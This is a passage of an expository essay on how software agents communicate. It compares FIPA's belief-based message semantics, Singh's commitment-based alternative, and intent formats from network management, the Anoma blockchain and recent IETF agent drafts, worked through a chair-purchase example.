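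3. An agent's beliefs and intentions are not public facts.
4. Therefore, rules about beliefs and intentions cannot serve as the standard.

Singh wanted a testable standard because different companies build the agents. If nobody can test a rule, any company can call its product compliant. Singh remarked that a designer could then establish compliance by commenting in the code that the program is correct.

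The second premise still allows many things to be checked, including the messages, the order in which they arrived, and whether chairs or money were delivered. It doesn't require everyone to see everything, because a court or a marketplace operator could check the evidence, as long as some existed.

The third premise is the most contentious. Outsiders usually can't see inside a competitor's agent, but Singh's claim applies even to an inspector who can read the code. Suppose one agent tells another that it is raining, and the inspector wants to know whether the first agent believes it. The inspector could look for "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs", but most agents have no such structure, and without one, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Even two agents with identical "beliefs" structures may behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Singh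 was writing about conventional programs, and researchers' ability to inspect the internals of language models may weaken this premise.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only about what a shared standard can require of agents built by strangers. Singh didn't deny that agents have beliefs and intentions, or that a designer may find it useful to think in those terms.

### The agreed price of $5

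Singh also showed that the mental conditions forbid some ordinary messages. For example, after two agents agree on a price, one might close the negotiation by saying, "Okay, so the price is $5." The conditions don't allow the speaker to inform the other agent of the price, because the speaker believes the other agent already knows it.

FIPA softened the condition a little. Arcol required the sender to establish that the receiver didn't already believe the content, while a FIPA sender need only avoid telling the receiver something it thinks the receiver knows. This still rules out restating agreed terms, because the sender thinks the receiver knows them. The sender can't use "confirm" either, since the receiver isn't unsure, or "disconfirm", since the receiver isn't wrong. It could send an "accept-proposal" message, which reports its own intention, but only if it doesn't think the receiver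 already knows about that intention. Buyers and suppliers restate agreed terms all the time, largely to have them on record, and FIPA's conditions don't allow a message for that purpose.

The sincerity requirement causes more trouble than repetition. Under FIPA's rules, a supplier that says "$5,000 is the lowest we can go" must believe it. Many negotiators would say it even if they didn't. They would be breaking the rule, which gives no one a way to detect this but still entitles the buyer to believe them. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but placed such cases outside the scope of its specification. Excluding them may be reasonable for a program that helps its own user, which was Arcol's original job. But a buyer and a supplier want different prices, so each has an obvious reason to mislead the other.

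In about 2001, FIPA asked researchers for approaches based on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states, according to Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis in their contribution to *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011). Jones was among those who submitted one. FIPA didn't follow up, and the definitions based on mental states became the standard. FIPA states in the standard that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to it.

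### Wooldridge's conformance problem

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge turned the complaint about testing into a precise question. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, calls a language's semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, states the problem roughly like this:

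```
Given:      a program π, and a communication language L with semantics S
Determine:  whether π respects S whenever it communicates in L
```

Checking that a program's messages have the right format is trivial. To check their meaning, Wooldridge treats each rule as a specification. If the rule for "inform" is that the sender believes the content, someone has to prove that the program sends "inform" only when it believes the content. Long-established methods for proving that programs meet specifications work on the program's states, meaning the values of its variables and the line it has reached. A proof about belief therefore needs a definition of which program states count as which beliefs, and Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to provide one for the mental states in FIPA's logic.

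A language becomes verifiable, on this view, when each term in its semantics corresponds to something in the states of a program. Wooldridge built a small language to show that this can be done, replacing belief with a technical notion of knowledge. A program knows φ if φ is true in every state that the program can't tell apart from its current one. If its variable x holds 5, it knows that x is 5, because x is 5 in every state that looks the same from the inside. The rule for "inform" is then:

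```
do_i(inform(j, φ))  ⇒  K_i φ
```

That is, whenever agent i informs agent j of φ, i knows φ. Wooldridge's example is a program of eight lines, here put partly into words:

```
0: x := 5
1: if x = 5 then go to 3
2: inform j that x is not 5
3: promise j not to say "x is more than 6" until x = 7
4: if x > 6 then go to 7
5: x := x + 1
6: go to 4
7: inform j that x is more than 6
```

Line 2 would be a false statement, but the program always skips it. At line 3 the program makes a promise about its own future messages. It then runs the loop twice, raising x from 5 to 7, before sending the message in line 7. That message is true and keeps the promise. Wooldridge argues that one can prove all of this from the program's text, without asking what the program "really" thinks.

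The solution requires the observer to have the source code, which a supplier is unlikely to give a customer. Knowledge in this sense also has to be true, so a supplier that relies on a courier could rarely know that the chairs will arrive on Friday. Wooldridge presented the language as a proof of concept and didn't propose it for serious use.

### Two replies in defence of mental states

One reply is to tie the semantics to a single programming language, as Vieira and colleagues did with AgentSpeak. They focused on what a message does to its receiver, because earlier definitions had mostly constrained the sender. Huget and Wooldridge (2004), in *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification*, took a similar approach with another agent language, MABLE. They used model checking, in which a tool automatically checks whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a specification.

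This refutes the claim that nobody can ever determine what a program believes. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is formally limited to AgentSpeak agents, although they hope that designers of other languages will use it as a model. It is much less useful in a marketplace, where a buyer can't require every supplier to write its agent in AgentSpeak and open the code for inspection. The approach looks much more practical within one company, where the same team builds all the agents.

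The other reply is to keep the mental conditions as advice, without testing for them. An engineer who reads FIPA's definition of "inform" learns when a well-behaved agent should send that message, even if nobody can check whether it does. Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, define the language itself through protocols. In their view, mental attitudes should connect what an agent thinks about a message with what it does in response. Singh accepts a similar division, so long as the private conditions only help a designer build an agent whose public behaviour meets the standard.

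The second reply is convincing, but accepting it means accepting Singh's conclusion, because advice that nobody can enforce may improve an agent but won't settle a dispute between two agents. Practice moved in the same direction. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, offers message types based on FIPA's performatives but, according to Chopra and colleagues, does not implement their semantics, so developers get the label "inform" without its conditions on belief.

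By 2011, the nine researchers who wrote that paper agreed that open systems need a semantics based on social facts, and that FIPA's is unsuitable for them. The group was hardly neutral, since it included Singh and several others who had developed social approaches of their own. They still disagreed about much else, including how far commitments can account for meaning.

### Commitments and their life cycle

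Singh and others developed an alternative in which a message changes what agents owe each other. In an auction, Singh notes, raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid. Clicking "submit" on a shopping site likewise authorises a charge to the customer's card, whatever the customer intended.

A commitment is a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another. It has four parts:

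```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)
```

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. For example, `C(supplier, buyer, buyer accepts $5,400, 40 chairs delivered by Friday)` means that the supplier must deliver 40 chairs by Friday if the buyer accepts the price. A commitment can go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Created | A message puts the commitment into force, usually before its condition has come true |
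| Detached | The condition comes true, and the debtor now owes the result outright |
| Discharged | The debtor brings about the result, which ends the commitment |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws or the creditor lets it go, as far as the rules allow |
| Violated | The debtor owes the result, and the deadline passes without it |

Agents can also pass their commitments to others, as when a supplier delegates a delivery to another firm. Singh uses the term "metacommitments" for the rules about what agents may do with their commitments. Without these rules, a debtor could cancel any commitment it found inconvenient. For instance, a metacommitment might let a supplier withdraw a quote before the buyer accepts it, but require a refund if the supplier withdraws it afterwards.

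Berges and colleagues express detaching and discharging as formal rules in the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after which events. When the creditor brings about the condition, the conditional commitment ends and an unconditional one begins. When the debtor brings about the result, the unconditional commitment ends. A program with a complete log of events can therefore compute who owes what at any moment, without inspecting either agent's internal state.

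Singh's formal definition of a promise requires the result to come about eventually, but sets no deadline. If the definition is taken literally, no observer could show that a supplier had broken such a promise, because the chairs might still arrive next year. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, who contributed to the 2011 paper, deal with this by attaching a time interval to the promise's content, so that the content definitely becomes true or false.

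### The chair sale in commitments

To run the chair sale, the two agents need to know what each message does in their market. Singh's contribution to the 2011 paper shows that this can vary even for a price quote, which reports the last trade on a stock exchange but is a firm offer in a shop. Singh concluded that researchers should stop looking for universal definitions and let each community of users write its own.

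Suppose that in this market a quote binds the supplier, and a buyer who bids lower releases the supplier from the quote and requests another. An acceptance binds both parties.

| Event | What the supplier owes the buyer | What the buyer owes the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier quotes $5,800 | Created: 40 chairs by Friday if the buyer accepts $5,800 | Nothing |
| The buyer bids $5,000 | Cancelled | Nothing |
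| The supplier quotes $5,400 | Created: 40 chairs by Friday if the buyer accepts $5,400 | Nothing |
| The buyer accepts | Detached: 40 chairs by Friday | Created: $5,400 within a week if 40 chairs arrive by Friday |
| 40 chairs arrive on Thursday | Discharged | Detached: $5,400 within a week |
| The buyer pays on Monday | Nothing | Discharged |

If only 30 chairs have arrived by the end of Friday, the supplier has violated its commitment, whether or not it meant to deliver 40 when it sent the quote. If it decides on Thursday that it would rather sell to someone else, it still owes the chairs, whereas FIPA's "agree" would only have recorded what the supplier once intended.

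Singh's semantics also solves the problem with the agreed price. When one agent informs another of something, it commits itself to that being true. The buyer can therefore repeat "so the price is $5,400" any number of times.

Commitments also let agents skip unnecessary steps. Many protocols fix the order of messages without defining their meaning, so an agent that skips a step breaks the protocol. Singh discusses a well-known protocol in which one party requests something and the other promises it. If the second party has already committed to honouring such requests, the separate promise is redundant. A supplier with a standing contract to fill the firm's orders could likewise skip the quote.

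This assumes that both sides compute the same record. Amit Chopra warns in the 2011 paper that messages can cross in transit. If the supplier withdraws its $5,400 quote just as the buyer accepts it, the buyer may conclude that the supplier owes it 40 chairs while the supplier concludes it owes nothing. Chopra and Singh had by then worked out rules to prevent such disagreements when handling commitments.

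### Objections to commitments

Frank Dignum objects in the same paper that commitments only move the difficulty elsewhere, because observers can determine what an agent owes but nothing in the theory connects that with what the agent will do. Chopra replies that commitments are meant to establish whether an agent has failed to meet an expectation, not to predict behaviour, and that any penalty is a separate matter. Chopra is right about the purpose, but Dignum's point will matter to a firm with an empty training room. The firm can prove that the supplier owes it ten more chairs, but it still needs a refund rule, a reputation system or a court for that proof to be of any use.

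Jamal Bentahar adds that an agent can keep every commitment and still misbehave, for instance by using unauthorised means. A buying agent that pays its supplier on time has kept its commitment, even if it had no permission to spend the money. Jones and Artikis also doubt that commitment alone is enough, and suggest that some protocols may need a notion of institutional power, such as an auctioneer's power to open an auction.

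They also question whether stating a fact creates a commitment at all. When a supplier says that its chairs are made of oak, the statement ought to be true, but perhaps only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. Statements are normally reliable signs of how things are, which isn't the same as creating a personal obligation. Singh answers that commitments can be practical or dialectical. Roughly, the supplier has a practical commitment to deliver the chairs and a dialectical one to stand by what it said about the oak.

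This matters for declared intents because they are statements too. In Singh's semantics, which follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a speaker who informs someone of something commits to three claims: that it is true, that the speaker believes it, and that the speaker has good reason to say it. The second claim makes sincerity a public obligation, but Singh concedes that other agents can't reliably check it in an open system. They might catch a contradiction between two messages, but often there won't be one.

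Suppose the buying agent declares that it seeks 40 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000. The first claim is that this declaration is true, which depends on the agent's own intention. The commitment is public, but whether it is satisfied depends on a fact as private as the beliefs and intentions in FIPA's definitions. Commitments therefore work well for a promise to pay but much less well for a statement of what an agent wants.

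The buyer could turn its declaration into a promise:

```
C(buyer, supplier, supplier offers 40 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000, buyer accepts)
```

Anyone can test that promise, but it commits the buyer to far more than the declaration did. The buyer would have to accept an offer of exactly $6,000 even if it could have got the chairs for $5,400. If it sent the same promise to two suppliers and both made a qualifying offer, it would have to buy 80 chairs.

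### What a commitment leaves out

Even a complete record of commitments doesn't show why an agent wants something. The supplier in the example has to deliver 40 chairs by Friday, but that obligation doesn't include the reason for the order, a training day. If the firm cancels the training day on Wednesday, the commitments don't change. The supplier might have been glad to keep the chairs for another customer, but it has no reason to ask whether the firm still needs them.

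The record also doesn't show what the agent would accept instead. Suppose the supplier discovers on Thursday that it has only 30 chairs. It will violate its commitment whether it delivers 30 chairs on Friday, all 40 on Monday or none at all. The commitment doesn't rank these outcomes, though the firm may care a great deal about the difference. The buyer's commitment has a gap too, because it depends on 40 chairs arriving and sets no price for 30.

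Definitions based on mental states don't automatically do better here. FIPA noted that a negotiating agent may bid one price and be prepared to accept another, but left this to a future extension. In either approach, an agent can put its reasons and fallback options in the content of a message, but neither approach provides a standard place for them or a rule for what the other agent should do with them.

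Designers can patch some of these gaps with further commitments. Singh mentions metacommitments that prescribe a substitute when an agent breaks a commitment. The parties could agree in advance, for example, that delivering 30 chairs on Friday is acceptable if the supplier takes $1,500 off the price. But someone has to foresee each case and write a clause for it, and supplying 35 chairs, or 40 in two colours, would need another clause.

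Chopra has worked on agents that use both private goals and public commitments. Such an agent starts from its own goals, looks for commitments from others that would make it reasonably sure of reaching them, and switches to a different set of commitments when circumstances change. Other agents see only the commitments, not the goals. If the agent were buying chairs, a supplier with 30 could suggest something useful only if the agent also told it which outcomes it would accept.

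## Writing an intent as limits on acceptable outcomes

A buyer can declare limits and accept any outcome within them. Engineers developed this approach mainly for managing computer networks and for trading on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Since late 2025, there have been several proposals to bring something similar to AI agents.

### The parts of an intent

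An intent of this kind has five parts, one of them optional:

```
intent  =  (x, A, ≽, t, s)
```

- `x` is the party whose aim it is, such as the firm that wants chairs.
- `A` is the set of outcomes that x would accept.
- `≽` is an optional ranking of the outcomes in A.
- `t` is the time at which the intent expires.
- `s` is the authorisation, some evidence that x allowed its agent to declare the intent.

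Nobody could list every acceptable outcome, so agents describe the set through constraints, the conditions that an outcome must meet. Let n be the number of chairs, d the day they arrive and p the total price in dollars. The buying agent's intent then contains this set:

```
A_buyer  =  { (n, d, p) :  n = 40,  d ≤ Friday,  p ≤ 6,000 }
```

Suppose the firm would also take fewer chairs, as long as it gets at least 30 and pays no more than $150 for each. One change to the constraints covers this:

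```
A_buyer  =  { (n, d, p) :  30 ≤ n ≤ 40,  d ≤ Friday,  p ≤ 150 × n }
```

The new set includes 30 chairs for $4,500, 35 chairs for $5,250 and every number of chairs in between, so nobody has to write a separate clause for each shortfall. But the set doesn't rank 40 chairs above 30. The firm can correct that by ranking outcomes by number of chairs, highest first, and then by price, lowest first.

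The expiry time protects the firm from a match that arrives after its training day. The signed authorisation protects the supplier, which would otherwise have only the agent's word that the firm wants to buy, though how much a signature proves is a separate question.

### Intents in networks and on blockchains

Network engineers use "intent" to mean what an operator wants from a whole network, as opposed to the settings of each device. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022; RFC 9315) defines it as a set of goals and outcomes that the operator declares without specifying how to achieve them. The document reflects the consensus of an Internet research group and isn't an Internet standard.

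In one example, the operator wants the network to use as much of its capacity as possible, even if service gets worse, as long as it stays less than 20% worse than its historical average. The 20% limit determines which outcomes are acceptable, and capacity use ranks them. An order to set up a connection from A to B over a particular path isn't an intent, because it specifies the configuration. A rule that raises an alert when traffic passes a threshold isn't one either, because it specifies a response to an event rather than an outcome.

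Clemm and colleagues also accept vaguer requests, such as collecting data whenever delays fluctuate "significantly". Such a request doesn't define which outcomes are acceptable until someone decides what counts as significant. They expect the system to work this out with the operator by proposing a more exact version and asking about anything it can't infer.

The blockchain project Anoma describes intents as commitments to a user's preferences over the possible states of a system. Its formal version is a function:

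```
I : H → S → {0, 1}
```

H is the history of states so far and S is a proposed new state. The function returns 1 if the user accepts S after H, and 0 otherwise.

| | RFC 9315 | Anoma |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the intent | The operator of a network | Any user of a shared system |
| Whose agreement it needs | Nobody else's | Usually that of other users, who have intents of their own |
| How exact it is | It may start out vague | It gives a definite yes or no for every new state |
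| What happens next | The system finds the steps, then keeps checking that the network still meets the intent | The intent takes effect exactly as written, or not at all |

The network definition fits what a firm tells its own agent well, especially if the aim is lasting, such as keeping 40 usable chairs in the training room. Anoma's definition is closer to what happens between a buyer and a supplier, since each has its own aims and can refuse. But Anoma's formula is narrower than its description in words. A buyer may strongly prefer paying $4,400 to paying $6,000, but a function that returns only 0 or 1 gives both prices a 1.

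Anoma's intents also bind whoever declares them, so a buyer again risks having to buy 80 chairs from two suppliers. Anoma's function can prevent this because it takes the history into account. The buyer adds the condition that it has not received the chairs in any earlier state, and the second sale then fails. This only works if both sales go through the same ledger.

A ledger can move digital money by itself, but it can't deliver furniture. Anoma illustrates this limit with an imaginary world of cows that coordinate through a perfect computer. If a cow commits to saying "moo" but stays silent, the computer can't make it moo, though the other cows will notice the contradiction and can shun it.

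### Matching the buyer with the supplier

With both chair intents in this form, a program can match them in four steps.

1. It puts the intents into the same terms. For example, both prices have to include delivery or both leave it out.
2. It discards any intent that has expired or lacks authorisation.
3. It finds the outcomes that belong to both sets. Here, the overlap is 40 chairs by Friday for between $4,400 and $6,000.
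4. If there is no overlap, it stops. Otherwise, it picks one outcome from the overlap.

The same steps work when the supplier has only 30 chairs. If it still wants at least $110 per chair and the buyer has declared the flexible version of its intent, they can agree on any total price from $3,300 to $4,500.

Picking the outcome requires a rule that neither intent contains. Economists often ask for a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no change would help one party without hurting another. That doesn't narrow the choice here, because every dollar off the price helps the buyer and costs the supplier a dollar, which makes every price in the range efficient. Adding rankings doesn't help either, because the two parties rank the prices in opposite orders.

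The matching rule therefore determines who gets the $1,600 between the limits. Splitting it equally gives a price of $5,200. The perfect computer in Anoma's thought experiment picks at random among the efficient states. If every price were equally likely, the average would also be $5,200, but a particular buyer might pay the full $6,000. A matchmaker could even charge the buyer $6,000, pay the supplier $4,400 and keep the difference, and both parties would still have received something they had declared acceptable.

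### Three intents that no pair can satisfy

Some intents only work in larger groups. Suppose the firm has no cash but has ten spare desks, which it will give up for 40 chairs. A hotel has 40 chairs and wants a projector for them. A school has a projector and wants ten desks. Here is what each would gain or lose:

| | Desks | Chairs | Projectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | −10 | +40 | 0 |
| Hotel | 0 | −40 | +1 |
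| School | +10 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two of them can trade, because the hotel doesn't want the firm's desks, the firm doesn't want the school's projector, and the school doesn't want the hotel's chairs. If all three swap at once, every column adds up to zero and everyone gets what they asked for.

*Anoma*, the project's white paper (Goes, Yin and Brink, 2022), treats each intent as part of a transaction that needs other parts to balance it. A solver, a party that searches for an outcome satisfying one or more declared intents, looks for those parts. It collects intents, finds a combination that balances and respects everyone's limits, and submits it as a single transaction, which the ledger carries out in full or not at all. Anyone can act as a solver, and solvers compete. An intent can offer a fee that its owner pays only if the intent goes through, and a solver may also be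 interested in the spread, the gap between what one side pays and the other receives.

The search grows quickly. A hundred intents contain 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and a useful combination may be larger still. Checking a proposed answer is much easier, because the ledger only has to test it against the limits of the parties involved. The firm therefore doesn't need to trust the solver to stay within the firm's limits, only to find a good outcome within them, and it can rely on competition between solvers instead of trust for that.

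Solvers can also supply missing facts. Goes and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who wants to offer a reward that depends on the current temperature in Berlin. She doesn't know the temperature, but she can name a data source she trusts and let a solver look it up.

Money removes much of the need for three-way swaps, since the firm could sell its desks to the school and buy chairs from the hotel. But the chairs might be gone by the time it has sold the desks. A joint match would remove that risk from the trades recorded on the ledger, but not from the physical deliveries, because the ledger can't ensure that either all three arrive or none do. If the school receives the desks but keeps its projector, the hotel is left with a record of what the school owes.

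### Four formats for the same limits

An agent can write its limits as ordinary text, typed fields (labelled slots that each take one kind of value), logical constraints, or a vector (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text).

| Format | The buyer's intent | Precision | Expressiveness | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | "We need 40 chairs by Friday and can't go over $6,000" | Depends on the writer | Almost unlimited | A person or a language model has to judge |
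| Typed fields | quantity: 40; max_total: 6000; currency: USD | High, if both sides define the fields alike | Only what the designer foresaw | Easy for a program |
| Logical constraints | 30 ≤ n ≤ 40 and p ≤ 150 × n | High, if both sides define the terms alike | Any combination of the defined terms | Easy for a given outcome, often hard when searching for one |
| Vector | Hundreds or thousands of numbers | Low for exact limits | Any topic, but only roughly | Gives a degree of similarity, without a yes or no |

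Natural language is the only one of these that can express a wish nobody planned for, such as chairs that "won't look cheap next to the new carpet". But two readers may disagree about whether an offer satisfies it.

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case against text. A language model represents information internally as long lists of numbers, which it has to compress into words to send a message. Different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the sender's exact state, and the errors may build up over many messages. They argue this from theory and other people's experiments, and call for models built to communicate in a more structured way.

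Zhou and colleagues show that text loses information, but a buyer doesn't need to transmit its whole internal state. The phrase "at most $6,000" preserves the limit. Swapping internal vectors would also require two models to organise meaning in the same way. Zhou and colleagues report that even similar models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, draw the boundaries of meaning differently, which would be a problem for vectors as well as for text.

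Typed fields avoid much of the guesswork only if both agents give the same labels the same meanings. *Semantic Interaction for IoA* (2026), a proposal about networks of agents from different makers, says that many of these agents' failures to work together come from incompatible vocabularies. Logical constraints also depend on shared definitions, since a formula about p is no clearer than the definition of p. But unlike simple fields, they can link one quantity to another, as the flexible chair intent links price to the number of chairs.

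Vectors are useful at an earlier step, for finding suppliers worth contacting. A request for "seating for a seminar" and a catalogue of "conference chairs" share no important words, but their vectors should be close together. Vectors are poorly suited to checking a price limit, because a $6,100 offer is very similar to a $6,000 one even when only the cheaper offer is acceptable.

### What current Internet-Drafts put in an intent

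Three recent proposals for agents, all Internet-Drafts, combine these formats. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for Internet protocols. They expire after six months unless renewed.

*AI-Native Network Protocol (AINP) for Semantic Agent Communication* (Nagulapalli, 2025) defines the most detailed message. A signed envelope names the sender and sets the message's lifetime in milliseconds. It contains one of six types of intent, each with a vector, typed fields and a budget. An example request for a plumber describes a leaking kitchen sink, gives a location and a time window, requires photos from before and after the repair, and caps the total at 200, without specifying a currency.

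AINP uses "intent" loosely. Its six intent types include invoices and free-form notes, neither of which has to state a desired outcome. Agents also negotiate and agree on terms before they send the intent.

Its bargaining rule can ignore the limits altogether. An agent may accept automatically when two prices are close enough, which the protocol measures like this:

```
score  =  1 − |offer − counteroffer| / (the larger of the two)
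```

Nagulapalli's example sets the threshold at 0.9. If the buyer offers its maximum of $6,000 and the supplier asks for $6,300, the score is about 0.95, so the buyer's agent could accept a price $300 above its limit. The score alone doesn't prevent this, so a careful developer would check the budget separately.

In *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use intents to choose which agent should handle a request. Their protocol, IAIP, does not cover human wishes such as "I'm having a bad experience" until an agent has turned them into a structured description. The resulting message has fields for constraints, context, priority, budget, privacy and the objective, which can be a vector or a structured description.

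A gateway, which keeps a register of what each agent can do, then processes the request:

1. It removes agents that can't meet fixed conditions such as the budget.
2. It ranks the rest by how closely their abilities match the objective. In one example, two translation agents score 0.92 and 0.85.
3. It returns the ranked list, and the requesting agent chooses from it.
4. If no agent scores high enough, it refers the request to a generalist agent, which can ask questions or bring in a person.

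The order makes sense because the exact limits exclude agents before the rough measure of similarity ranks them. But the gateway compares one agent's intent with other agents' advertised abilities, not several intents with one another, so it wouldn't find the exchange of desks, chairs and a projector.

*IDL* (Feng, 2026) mainly describes agents rather than individual intents. An agent's description covers what it can do, which kinds of intent it can take part in, what it will negotiate and how far it may act without approval. In Feng's example, a travel agent may spend up to $1,000 on its own and can negotiate a maximum price from $500 to $1,000. Limits of different kinds apply together. If a program doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat the action as outside the agent's authority and escalate it. This is a sensible default, and a buyer's intent could use it too, so that a supplier that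 didn't understand a requirement for "fire-rated" chairs would have to ask about it instead of ignoring it.

In Feng's sample conversation, the travel agent proposes a trip to Vienna that balances cost and speed. An airline's agent asks for the traveller's policy and learns that the budget is $800 and the ticket must be refundable. It then offers a flight for $640. The message labelled as the intent therefore contained the objective but not the limits.

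The three proposals fill in the parts of an intent quite differently:

| Part | AINP | IAIP | IDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome sought | Typed fields and a vector | A vector or a structured description | A type of intent and an objective, in sample messages only |
| Limits | Constraints and a budget | Constraints and a budget | Ranges that the agent will negotiate |
| Ranking | No general field | Preferences share a field with limits | A choice of objective, such as lowest cost |
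| Expiry | A lifetime in milliseconds | A limit on forwarding, not on time | A time limit on negotiation |
| Authorisation | The sender's signature | The sender's signature | The agent's login identity and, optionally, a chain of delegation |

The IETF hasn't endorsed any of the three. They are proposals by individuals, though IAIP's heading misleadingly names a "DMSC Working Group". IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* describes a meeting to discuss whether such gateways need standards, and the organisers didn't intend the meeting to form a working group. AINP expired in May 2026, and the May version of IAIP expired on 26 November. IDL remains valid until 29 January 2027.

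None of the drafts reports a working implementation or a test either. AINP's figures, such as delivering at least 95% of intents correctly, are targets. IAIP leaves most security questions to other proposals. IDL doesn't define an exact message format, so two developers could both follow it and still build agents that can't read each other's descriptions.

Interest in the wider problem is much stronger than support for any one solution. In non-binding votes at a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants favoured forming a group on agent communication by 154 to 51 but opposed its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

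Blockchains provide better evidence that matching by outcome can work. *Intent-Based Architecture and Their Risks* (Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn, 2023) notes that traders had already used simple intents for years. For example, a limit order lets anyone take 100 units of one currency from a trader's account if the trader gets at least 200 units of another. But two digital currencies are much easier to describe and hand over than a room full of furniture.

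### Why state outcomes instead of steps?

Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn contrast an intent with an ordinary blockchain transaction. The transaction fixes the steps and the price, while the intent names what the user wants and the most they will pay. The case for preferring intents rests on five premises:

1. People care about the result and not about the steps that produce it.
2. The party that carries out a request often knows more about the available steps than the party that makes it.
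3. A request that fixes the steps rules out better ones that the sender didn't know about.
4. Senders can check a result more easily than a long series of steps.
5. Everything within the declared limits really is acceptable to the sender.

If all five premises hold, the sender does better by declaring the limits and leaving the rest to others. Anoma compares this to using a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. Programmers who wrote every instruction themselves would usually waste time and get a slower program. Goes and colleagues support the fourth premise by criticizing existing blockchains, where users must understand every step of a transaction to know that it is safe. Few do, so they approve transactions they don't understand.

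The compiler comparison leaves out incentives. A compiler gains nothing from producing a slow program, but a supplier or solver that knows more than the buyer can use that knowledge for its own benefit. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn say that when traders get a bad deal from the parties executing their transactions, it is usually because the transaction left those parties a lot of freedom. For example, a trader may allow the price to move a little before the trade goes through. Someone who sees the order can buy first, push the price up to the trader's limit and then sell at a profit. Intents increase this risk because they leave even more open.

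Declaring a ranking along with the limits only partly solves this. If the buyer declares that it prefers lower prices, a third party can see that $6,000 was its worst acceptable outcome. But the buyer could show that the solver cheated only if it knew that a better offer was available. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn therefore want systems to publish how they execute intents, as far as privacy allows.

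Declaring a limit also weakens the buyer's bargaining position, which gives the buyer a reason to misstate it. The design by Goes and colleagues can keep a batch of intents encrypted until the batch closes, so that a supplier can't adjust its limit after seeing the buyer's. But solvers see all the intents once they are decrypted, so the buyer relies on solvers competing for its business.

That competition may not last. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn worry that a few solvers could come to handle most intents, because users prefer solvers they already trust and newcomers need a long time to earn that trust. Anyone who can profit from an intent also has a reason not to share it with rivals. In the worst case, a single solver handles everything and keeps most of the gains. The warning is somewhat credible because it appeared on the website of Paradigm, a firm that invests in this technology. Anoma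 replies that users decide where to send their intents and can reward solvers that treat them well, but admits that no protocol can do much if they don't. Software agents might be better at this than people, since an agent could compare the results of hundreds of past purchases before choosing a solver, provided that solvers published those results.

Under the fifth premise, the sender has to think of every constraint that matters and will often leave some out.

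The first premise is false for many purchases. A firm may refuse chairs made with forced labour, even if they are identical to other chairs. One of the network intents listed by Clemm and colleagues is to keep certain traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if the service gets worse. They classify this as an outcome, but it restricts how the data travels. Anoma's function can also cover such wishes, because it takes the history as an input and can reject a state reached in the wrong way. But it can only use what the history contains, and a ledger of furniture sales probably won't include working conditions at the factory.

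Each condition on how an intent is fulfilled also removes some of the freedom that made the intent useful. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn treat an ordinary transaction as the extreme case, an intent that allows exactly one change. If the firm specified the factory, courier, delivery hour and exact price, its intent would be an ordinary purchase order.

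## Ambiguous and incomplete intents

A firm that doesn't specify a factory or courier must still state every limit it cares about, in words that the supplier's agent will interpret as the firm does. The chair order can fail to do this in four ways.

| Fault | In the chair order | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Wording with two readings | "By Friday" may mean that the chairs leave the warehouse by Friday or that they reach the firm by then | The chairs spend the training day in a van |
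| Missing constraint | The building's insurer insists on fire-rated chairs, and the intent doesn't mention it | 40 chairs arrive on time, and the firm can't use them |
| Unsettled aim | The firm has never decided whether it prefers 30 chairs on Friday or 40 on Monday | The supplier runs short, and its agent has to choose for the firm |
| One term, two uses | Both agents write "total price", but only the buyer's figure includes delivery | The firm expects to pay $6,000 and gets a bill for $6,240 |

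An intent is underspecified when it is compatible with several courses of action that the principal would not value equally. Ambiguous wording doesn't always make an intent underspecified. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context. For example, "by Friday" could mean dispatched or delivered by Friday, but both readings set the same deadline if the supplier always delivers on the day of dispatch. A request can also be underspecified without being ambiguous. "40 chairs" has one sensible reading, but because it omits the fire rating, the supplier could send chairs that the firm can't use.

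The faults also differ in who could notice them. A careful reader can spot the two meanings of "by Friday". Noticing the missing fire rating requires knowledge of the building, and only the firm can decide what its aim is. Neither agent can tell from its own side that the two use "total price" differently, because the term seems clear to each.

### What a fixed schema cures

A fixed message schema can handle an ambiguous phrase like "by Friday" if its designer anticipates the ambiguity and replaces the phrase with a field for the latest arrival time. Required fields also catch omissions, but only those the designer foresaw. A furniture schema might require a quantity, a budget and an address but have no field for a fire rating or the width of the lift.

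A required field can hide the fact that a principal hasn't decided what it wants. If the schema requires a minimum quantity, the buying agent may enter 40 because the firm once mentioned that number. The message is then valid but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the principal wants, since the firm hasn't chosen a minimum. If the field accepted "undecided", the message would at least show that the choice is still open.

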